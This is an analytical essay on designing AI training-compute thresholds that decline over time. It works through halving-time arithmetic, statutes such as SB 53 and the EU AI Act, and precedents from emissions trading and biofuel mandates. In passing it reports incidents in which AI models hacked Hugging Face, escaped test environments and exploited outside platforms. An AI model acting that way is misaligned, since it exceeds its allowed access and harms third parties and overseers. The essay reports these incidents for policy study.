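# Three ways to make an AI compute threshold fall: a fixed schedule, a re-estimated index, or the cost of reproducing a reference model

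## What compute thresholds do and why a fixed one weakens

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or limit applies. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all enacted one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the three states' duties concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each threshold is a fixed number, but training methods keep improving, so a model of a given ability takes less computation to train each year. As a result, the threshold gradually stops matching the models that legislators meant to cover.

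A legislature that wants a compute threshold to keep marking the same level of capability can make it fall over time. It could write a rate of decline into the statute, have an agency recompute the threshold from measured progress, or set the threshold at the compute currently needed to match a particular older model. All three methods depend on the same few quantities.

### Training compute as a first filter

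An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this count with the speed of a chip, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-review article, likens the count to the distance a car has travelled.

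In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need about half a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A real run would take longer because chips in use fall short of their rated speed.

Much of the case for compute as a legal trigger follows from that arithmetic. A developer knows before training how many chips it has booked and for how many weeks, so it can tell whether a run will cross the threshold. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. And because training costs rise with compute, a high enough threshold exempts universities and small firms. Capability tests require at least a partly trained model, and user counts require a released one. Heim and Koessler concede that capability tests and direct estimates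 of risk track danger better than compute does, but they would still use compute first because the better measures are harder to take and mostly become available later.

A compute threshold is meant to serve as little more than a filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's notice and require the developer to evaluate it, and the evaluation should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A harmless model above the threshold causes its developer some unnecessary work, which the evaluation can cut short, but if a dangerous model falls below it, the law gives no one a reason to examine that model.

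Researchers have found that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls smoothly as training compute rises. These patterns, called scaling laws, are the basis for linking compute to ability. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Compute is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is less reliable as a guide to the harm a model could cause.

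There is also no standard way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, partly because fine-tuning (later, smaller rounds of training) usually added only about 1% to the total. The EU AI Act's recitals count all compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data. The choice matters because Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

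Heim and Koessler argue that developers will find a compute threshold hard to evade, because training with less compute to stay under it produces a weaker and therefore less risky model. But they make this claim for a given architecture and training algorithm. If the algorithm improves, a developer can stay under the threshold without giving up any capability. Heim and Koessler recognize this and treat it as gradual technical progress rather than evasion, but the gains compound.

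### The lines in the statute books

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold into American policy in October 2023, requiring developers to notify the government of training runs above it. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the threshold remained in state law. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in August 2026, compares the statutes as follows.

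| Law | Line | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | The amendments dropped a $100 million floor on compute cost and the coverage of distilled models, in favour of California's wording |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same line as California |
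| European Union, AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may rebut |

The European threshold differs from the American ones in size and in letting developers rebut the presumption it creates. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models. The standard for rebuttal therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, even though the compute threshold is fixed.

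None of these laws has a formula for changing its compute threshold. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold, and mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as grounds, but leaves it to the Commission whether to act and by how much. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators met opponents' concerns by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and by excluding models below the compute threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) does contain a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

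The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ threshold. When the executive order introduced it in 2023, no model on the market had used that much compute, so legislators were guessing at what a model above the threshold would be able to do. The first model to reach it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025.

### Algorithmic progress and the halving time

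Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the training compute, or number of operations, needed for a given capability. It includes new architectures, better training algorithms and more efficient use of data. It excludes cheaper or faster chips, which lower the price of each operation but not the number needed. The statutory thresholds are set as a number of operations.

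Suppose that the compute needed for some capability falls g-fold each year. If the capability needs C₀ FLOP today, then after t months it needs

C(t) = C₀ / g^(t/12).

The halving time h is the time in which this requirement falls by half. Setting g^(h/12) equal to 2 and solving for h gives, in months,

h = 12 ln 2 / ln g.

A twofold yearly fall has a halving time of 12 months, a threefold fall about 7.6 months, and a sixfold fall about 4.6 months. Tripling g from 2 to 6 shortens the halving time by about 60%. Estimates of the true rate vary widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older research that implies a halving time of nine months, or about a 2.5-fold fall each year.

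The threshold error is the legal threshold divided by the compute actually needed for the capability that the law is meant to catch. At 1, the threshold is exactly right. Above 1 it is too lenient, because a developer can reach the capability while staying below the threshold, and below 1 it is too strict. A fixed threshold that starts out exactly right has a threshold error of g^(t/12) after t months.

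| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Threshold error after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 6 | 36 | 216 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a target capability required 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. By December 2026 it would require about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slowest of these rates, 3.4 × 10²⁴ at the middle one and 4 × 10²³ at the fastest. The American threshold would be far too high at all three rates. The European threshold, if it were aimed at the same capability, would also be too high at the two faster rates.

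The calculation assumes a steady rate and a single capability, and neither assumption is safe. Progress may come in jumps, and a method that makes a model much better at mathematics may do little for its knowledge of biology. Some ways of reaching a capability with little compute are also hard to include in any estimate of g. The Center for Data Innovation points to distillation, and to techniques that shrink an existing model while keeping much of its behaviour. The developer of the resulting model needs little compute because it builds on a model that took a great deal to train. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do much of their computing after training, when a user asks a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

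A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. Developers' budgets have grown as their methods have improved, and the Center cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some people take this as a reason to raise the threshold. The weakening described here can happen at the same time, because the best models below the threshold can become more capable while the number above it grows.

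### Frontier models under 10²⁶

Until late 2026 outsiders had to infer most of this, because the leading laboratories keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its work on scaling safely, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some took considerably less compute. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms.

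*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes training done after pre-training, so it appears to be a broad count. The same models would be even lower on the narrower count that Heim and Koessler prefer.

Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov notes, however, that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the line, and then works through a conjecture about one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. If that model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that arrived after its pre-training cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, a developer could now match it with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a fixed threshold weakens. A model well above the line when Anthropic trained it would soon have an equal right at the line, with no change in the law.

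McCandlish's statement shows that a model can be at or near the frontier and still fall below the threshold in all three state laws. It does not show how many of these models also fall below the European threshold, because "considerably less" than 10²⁶ may still be more than 10²⁵. Estimating a rate of progress would require knowing how much compute the same capability took at an earlier date, and the statement does not specify a capability to compare.

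Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, arguing that Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal somewhat more credible than one that would mainly affect other companies. But it would lower the threshold only once, and the new threshold would be as lenient as today's once the compute needed for a given capability had fallen tenfold. That would take about 40 months if the compute needed fell twofold each year, 25 months if it fell threefold and 15 months if it fell sixfold. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, which would make the time shorter than any of these figures.

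It is less clear whether the fixed line has already let a serious incident go unregulated. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen SB 53. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10²⁶ line for the incident escaping regulation. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state's position was that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The state could equally have meant the size of the model or the kind or degree of harm. McCandlish has also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, which would include those for OpenAI's models. So the incident is weak evidence about the compute line,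 and the disclosure about Claude is much better.

On 18 November 2026 California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report prepared by its Government Operations Agency with outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's announcement of the report, says it follows dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but does not attribute those incidents to the level of the compute threshold. The main recommendations are baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage, wider incident reporting, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. They do not include a lower compute threshold. Standards for all developers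 would cover models under 10²⁶ FLOP without a change to the threshold, but the state would still have to decide which models deserve the most demanding scrutiny, and the arguments for using compute as an easy first filter would apply to that decision too.

### Three designs and three tests

In the formulas below, T(t) is the legal threshold t months after the rule takes effect, and T₀ is its starting value.

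Under a fixed schedule, the statute sets both the starting threshold and the halving time H at which it declines, whatever progress turns out to be:

T(t) = T₀ / 2^(t/H).

Under a re-estimated index, an agency periodically recomputes a measure of algorithmic progress, A(t), which starts at 1, and divides the starting threshold by it:

T(t) = T₀ / A(t).

Under a reproduction-cost threshold, the line equals the current estimate of the compute needed to match a reference model R, a named model whose capability the regulator measures once and then holds fixed:

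T(t) = Ĉ(R, t).

The hat on the C marks an estimate, since nobody observes the true requirement directly. If progress were perfectly steady, the same for every capability and measured without error, all three rules would produce the same line from the same starting point. None of those conditions holds, so the rules produce different lines. The schedule relies on a forecast that legislators make once, the index on a repeated measurement of general progress, and the reproduction-cost threshold on a repeated estimate for one level of capability.

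Leaving aside whether a court would uphold them, the designs differ in accuracy, predictability and resistance to gaming. Accuracy is how close the threshold error stays to 1 over the life of the rule, counting errors in both directions. Predictability is how far ahead, and how narrowly, a developer planning a training run or a regulator planning its workload can know the threshold for a given date. A constant 10²⁶ is perfectly predictable, even if its accuracy is poor. Resistance to gaming is how little anyone with a stake in the outcome can gain by acting strategically, such as by rushing or delaying a run to fall on the better side of a revision, or by keeping an efficient method secret so that the official estimate of progress is too low.

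## The case for a decline rate preset in law

With a start date t₀ written into the statute, the formula for a fixed schedule becomes

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−(t − t₀)/H),

where H is the legislature's choice and may or may not match the true halving time, h.

Suppose the line stands at 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 January 2027.

| Date | Threshold if H = 8 months | Threshold if H = 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
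| 1 July 2027 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 January 2028 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 July 2028 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 January 2029 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 July 2029 | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 January 2030 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that estimates a halving time of eight months, equal to a 2.83-fold fall each year. A halving time of twelve months matches the slow end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is roughly two- to sixfold a year. The threshold falls below the European Union's 10²⁵ in March 2029 on the eight-month schedule and in April 2030 on the twelve-month schedule.

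### What a drafter has to decide

The starting value matters as much as the rate, because any error in it persists throughout the schedule. If 10²⁶ suited the target capability in October 2023, a schedule that starts from 10²⁶ in 2027 leaves out three years of progress. A drafter could account for those years by running the formula from October 2023. The threshold on 1 January 2027 would then be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ with a twelve-month halving time, close to the 10²⁵ that Anthropic recommends, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ with an eight-month one.

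Setting the halving time requires both a forecast and a judgment about which mistake is worse. A legislature that would rather examine some harmless models than miss a dangerous one can choose an H shorter than its best estimate of h.

A threshold that falls along a smooth curve changes every day, and training runs last for months, so the statute has to specify whether a run's start date or end date determines which threshold applies. For example, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might start in June 2027 and end in October. Under the eight-month schedule, the threshold falls below that figure on 1 September, so the run would be exempt if the start date counts and covered if the end date counts.

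Dated steps are easier to print and to follow, but the threshold is too high between them. If it drops to the eight-month curve every 1 January, it is 2.8 times the curve's value by 31 December. Half-yearly steps reduce that ratio to 1.7, and developers gain less by timing a training run around the date. The tidiest version is probably a half-yearly table like the one above, with the table itself enacted as law.

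The threshold also cannot usefully fall forever. On the eight-month schedule it would reach 10²² FLOP in late 2035, which 16 Nvidia H100 chips can perform in about a week. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) expects compute regulation to become infeasible at some point if methods keep improving, for example once a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. The drafter therefore needs to set a floor, an end date, and a rule for what happens if the legislature has not acted by then. The last value could stay in force, the threshold could return to 10²⁶ FLOP, or the duty could lapse. Keeping the last value is the only option that gives opponents of the law no reason to stall.

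### The argument for fixing the rate in advance

If legislators do nothing, the present American statutes keep the threshold at 10²⁶. A schedule would lower it by default, and anyone who wanted it higher would have to win a vote. This is a considerable advantage because a legislature may take two years to pass a bill, and the compute needed for a capability may fall several-fold in that time.

With a schedule, no one has to measure progress, and the measurements are poor. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. An agency required to measure progress would have to choose a figure within that range at every revision and defend it against companies with money at stake. The agency could correct its mistakes, whereas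 a preset schedule would keep repeating them, and this is a strong argument for the agency on accuracy. But the argument assumes that the agency's estimates would be much better than the legislature's guess, which the present spread of figures does not guarantee.

A preset rate also lets companies and regulators plan. A company that signs a contract in 2027 for chips arriving in 2029 can look up the threshold for the month its training run will start. The regulator can use the same table to decide how many evaluators to hire. Neither needs the other's data, and a court can check the threshold with a calculator.

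Finally, a schedule lets elected legislators decide how much scrutiny to impose and on how many developers, which is a political question. A legislature as wary of delegation as California's was over SB 53 could use a preset rate to lower the threshold over time without giving any power to an agency.

The weak point is still the forecast used to set the rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growth in compute budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most measured progress. If so, a rate written in calendar months is reliable only to the extent that developers' spending grows predictably.

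Nobody seems to have proposed a complete falling schedule for AI, with a starting value, a rate and dates. The closest proposal is in Yudkowsky (2023), *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, a TIME essay excerpted in the forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would move "downward over the coming years" to offset more efficient algorithms, but gave no rate and did not say who would choose one.

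*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a LessWrong post, proposes a fixed calendar for raising a threshold rather than lowering it. Every 1 January the regulator would raise the maximum permitted size of a training run. Developers would submit models by 30 June, and those that passed evaluation would get approval on 31 December. If none passed, the next increase would be postponed. The post argues that announcing the pace in advance makes a temporary pause less likely to become permanent. The same reasoning applies to a falling threshold, because developers can believe in a rate that is already law. The post leaves open what the pace should be and whether the regulator should be able to adjust it with notice, which are also the hard parts of designing a falling schedule. No legislature has tried the eight- and twelve-month schedules above, so the evidence on how preset schedules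 work in practice has to come from other fields.

### The European emissions cap

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the total greenhouse gases that power stations, factories and some transport may emit. Each covered company must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits, and the cap fixes how many new allowances exist. The cap falls each year by a preset amount called the linear reduction factor. *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief, gives the rates: 1.7% a year up to 2020, 2.2% from 2021, 4.3% for 2024 to 2027 and 4.4% from 2028.

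Those percentages refer to a fixed base, the average yearly number of allowances in 2008 to 2012, so they do not compound, according to *Increasing Climate Protection Ambition* from DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority. A factor of 4.3% therefore removes the same 84 million allowances every year, and the cap falls in a straight line towards zero. A straight-line decline would suit a compute threshold badly. Cutting 4.4% of the starting value each year would still leave a threshold of 10²⁶ at 8.7 × 10²⁵ after three years, while a straight line steep enough to halve the threshold in the first year would reach zero at the end of the second. Algorithmic progress divides the compute requirement, so the schedule has to divide the threshold rather than subtract a fixed amount.

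The cap first ran into serious trouble after 2008, when recession cut emissions and companies bought cheap international credits while the EU kept issuing allowances on the preset schedule. By 2013 the surplus exceeded two billion allowances, about a year's emissions, and the price had fallen from nearly €30 to below €5. The EU first postponed auctions of 900 million allowances. In 2019 it started the Market Stability Reserve, which withholds allowances from auction whenever the surplus exceeds a set level. The reserve responds to a measured quantity, so in effect the EU added an index to its schedule after the schedule alone had failed.

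Later changes came more from politics than from bad forecasts. In 2023 the EU raised its 2030 target for emissions cuts in the covered sectors from 43% to 62% below 2005 levels (Umweltbundesamt, 2023). Lawmakers roughly doubled the reduction factor. They also removed 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026, to bring the cap to where it would have been if the steeper decline had begun in 2021. Starting a compute schedule from 2023 instead of 2027 would make the same kind of correction.

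The pressure now is to slow the decline. At the current rate the supply of new allowances would approach zero around 2039 or the early 2040s, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal publishing site. The European Commission's *Voorstel ETS herziening* recounts that in March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, asked for a review that would steady the carbon price and soften its effect on electricity bills. In July the Commission proposed slowing the decline, with factors of 3.7% for 2031 to 2035 and 1.7% for 2036 to 2040. The proposal would also halve the rate at which the reserve takes in allowances, from 24% to 12%, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The Parliament and the member states still need to agree to it, and in November Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*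 (2026) described the reform as being in retreat.

So the schedule survived for two decades, but its rate changed. A steel company that looked up the 2028 factor in the law as it stood in 2018 would have found 2.2%, half the present figure. A later legislature can change a preset rate, so it is less useful for planning ten years ahead than the formula suggests. It was more reliable over three years, because the changes went through a long and public legislative process.

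### The American biofuel volumes

The Renewable Fuel Standard is the harsher precedent. In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, the US Congress set in advance how many gallons of renewable fuel refiners and importers had to blend into the country's transport fuel each year. The required total rose from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, or about 10% a year. The cellulosic biofuel industry, which makes fuel from grasses, wood and crop waste, barely existed in 2007. The law required the cellulosic part of the total to rise from 100 million gallons in 2010 to 16 billion in 2022, or about 53% a year.

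The industry did not develop on time. For 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the cellulosic requirement from 100 million gallons to about 6.5 million. For 2012, the agency cut it from the statutory 500 million gallons to less than 9 million, but producers made only about 20,000 gallons that counted toward it. In January 2013, a federal appeals court struck down the 2012 figure because the agency had biased its projection upward to encourage the industry, while the law called for a neutral estimate. By 2022, the requirement was 630 million gallons, 4% of the statutory volume.

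Congress had foreseen some of this, and the Act requires the EPA to lower the cellulosic volume whenever projected production falls short. Another clause requires the agency to rewrite the remaining volumes after it waives at least 20% of a volume two years running, or at least 50% in one year. These provisions kept the programme going but removed the schedule's main advantage. Refiners could no longer rely on the table in the Act and had to wait for a yearly agency forecast, which was often late. The requirement for 2014 came out in November 2015. The EPA first used the rewriting clause in June 2022, the last year the table covered. Since 2023 the agency has set the volumes itself.

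A compute schedule could include the same kind of valve, a clause that reopens the rate if measured progress differs from it by some factor. The biofuel record suggests that this clause has to be narrow, because if an agency revises the figure every year, the schedule becomes a re-estimated index and the table in the law is out of date.

Compute also differs from these cases in a way that counts against the schedule, because a threshold that falls too slowly produces no comparable signal. Europe's mistake showed up in the allowance price, and the American one showed up as fuel that nobody could buy. With compute, the official record looks the same as if the schedule were working.

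### Setting the line very low once

Another way to deal with progress is to set the threshold so far below the dangerous level of compute that it can stay fixed for some time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, does this in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

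The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose it because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress." MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and that the treaty would take perhaps one or two years to enter into force, during which models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would become more capable.

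If a dangerous capability requires M times the legal compute limit today, and that requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the buffer lasts ln M / ln g years. The table shows how long it lasts for a capability that now requires 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, and for one that requires 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
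|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The last two rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which compared models released between 2023 and 2025 and obtained 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it combined the results. The paper forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Across that interval, a hundredfold margin lasts from ten months to more than six years. Once the one or two years before the treaty takes effect are subtracted, the margin lasts another two to three years at the 3-fold rate, at most eight months at 16-fold, and almost no time at 60-fold.

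Unlike an ordinary statute, MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and limit monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. If those controls worked, the buffer would have to cover only the progress made before the treaty took effect and any made illegally afterwards. Barnett, a co-author of the treaty, thinks some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. If a state adopted 10²⁴ for its reporting duties without restricting research, progress in training methods would use up its margin at the full rate.

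A low fixed threshold starts far too strict, is correct (a threshold error of 1) at a moment nobody can observe, and then becomes too lenient. The early strictness is worth accepting in a ban motivated by fear of extinction. It looks less attractive in a transparency law, since a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs only around a million dollars by MIRI's estimate. The eight-month schedule would not lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP until June 2031.

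The treaty's threshold would not stay fixed either. The head of its technical body could change it immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. Once progress had used up the buffer, any lasting reduction would need both governments to agree at that time. A treaty could avoid this by combining a low starting threshold with a preset decline that both governments accept when they sign.

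## Recomputing the threshold from measured progress

The re-estimated index divides the starting threshold by measured progress:

T(t) = T₀ / A(t).

A(t) is the compute needed to reach the target capability at the base date, divided by the compute needed at time t. Once developers can reach the capability with a quarter of the operations, A is 4 and the threshold is a quarter of its starting value. The formula works just as well if progress stops for two years and then jumps.

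Nobody observes A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output not explained by growth in labour and capital. Algorithmic progress is likewise estimated as the gain in capability not explained by extra training compute. Any error in measuring capability or compute therefore becomes an error in A, and this rule would carry it into the legal threshold.

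### Working through an update

Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 January 2027 and the agency updates it every January. In late 2027 the agency estimates that compute requirements have fallen sixfold, so the threshold for 2028 is 10²⁶ / 6, or 1.7 × 10²⁵. A year later, with better data, it estimates that requirements fell only fourfold in the first year and fourfold again in the second.

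If the statute requires the agency to recalculate from the base date at each update, total progress is 4 × 4 = 16 and the threshold for 2029 is 6.3 × 10²⁴. If it instead requires the agency to divide the last threshold by the progress made since the last update, the result is 1.7 × 10²⁵ / 4 = 4.2 × 10²⁴, a third lower because it still includes the earlier overestimate of progress. With this chained method, an agency that overstated progress by 20% at each of five updates would end up with a threshold 2.5 times too low, even if it later discovered every mistake.

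Restarting from the base date also has drawbacks. By 2032 the agency would be comparing new models with models from 2027, which few people would still run. The threshold could also move in a year when the only change was a reanalysis of old data. And Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so measured progress depends on the scale at which one measures it. In an example with invented numbers, a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The statute should probably require the agency to measure A at a specified scale near the current threshold, and to restart from the base date until the old comparison becomes impractical. The agency could then adopt a new base date.

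An index also lags behind progress. Suppose the data are d months old when a new threshold takes effect, and the threshold stays in force for u months. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the threshold is too high by a factor of g^(d/12) on its first day and g^((d+u)/12) on its last, even if the agency's estimate was exactly right for the date of the data. With data six months old, the errors are as follows.

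| Yearly fall in compute needed | Error on the day of the update | Just before the next update, if yearly | If half-yearly | If quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 14.7 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 31.6 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

A plain yearly index is therefore too lenient throughout the year while progress continues, and a fixed schedule with the right rate would be much more accurate. The agency can remove most of this error by projecting the latest measured rate forward to the middle of the coming period. With yearly updates and six-month-old data, that means dividing by one more year's progress. If progress is a steady threefold per year, the threshold then goes from 0.6 to 1.7 times its correct value over the year. Like a fixed schedule, this method relies on a forecast, but only a one-year forecast that the agency replaces at the next update.

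### The regression on language-model results

The standard historical estimate of A comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the publication date and the loss on a standard collection of text. Their starting point was a scaling law that relates the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, a token being a word or a piece of one:

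L = E + P/N^α + Q/D^β.

E is the error that no model can remove, and P, Q, α and β are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. A model published Y years after a reference date behaves in their equation as if it had N × e^(μY) parameters and D × e^(νY) tokens, and the regression finds the values of μ and ν that fit the data best. From these they calculated how long it takes for the parameters needed to reach a given loss to halve (h_N), and the same for tokens (h_D). Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add:

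1/h = 1/h_N + 1/h_D.

If parameters and tokens each had a halving time of 16 months, for example, compute would have one of 8 months.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and compared how well each predicted observations left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). After three years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slowest rate in the interval and to 3.9 × 10²³, about 45 times lower, at the fastest.

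This is useful as a history of a decade, but an agency would have trouble running an index on it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn that their model cannot give reliable figures for short periods, which a yearly update would need. They also measured only pre-training, and they could not distinguish better data from better use of data. The latter problem matters less here, since both lower the compute a developer needs.

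A later objection is that the regression treats every laboratory as equally advanced at any given date. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that correcting this assumption might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower, and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal." Re-running the original method on updated data also widened the interval, to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

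### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on a collection of text says little about whether a model can write software or plan an experiment. Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers set for models, come closer to that, but most of them become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by putting models and tests on a single scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty B, and the predicted score is

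score = σ(s(C − B)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get 50%. Models that took several tests connect the easy ones to the hard ones, so the method can compare two models that never took the same test. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 stands at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, at 2.65.

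They next had to work out how much capability a developer gets from compute alone. For a model trained with F operations, they wrote

C = k ln F + b,

where k is the return to compute and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Companies often train one recipe at several sizes, and within such a family b stays the same, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models had enough data. They gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, with an average of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

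With k in hand, the researchers calculated b for the models at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k converts that gain into compute:

A(1 year) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9.

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year, the figure in the worked update above, with a range from no fall to a 50-fold fall. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The first two LLaMA generations imply falls of about fivefold and fourfold, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. An agency with the same evidence would have to decide whether to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁵ or to 5 × 10²⁴ after one year, based on four models from one company. More years of data would not resolve this, because an error in k distorts the whole estimate and the distortion grows each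 year.

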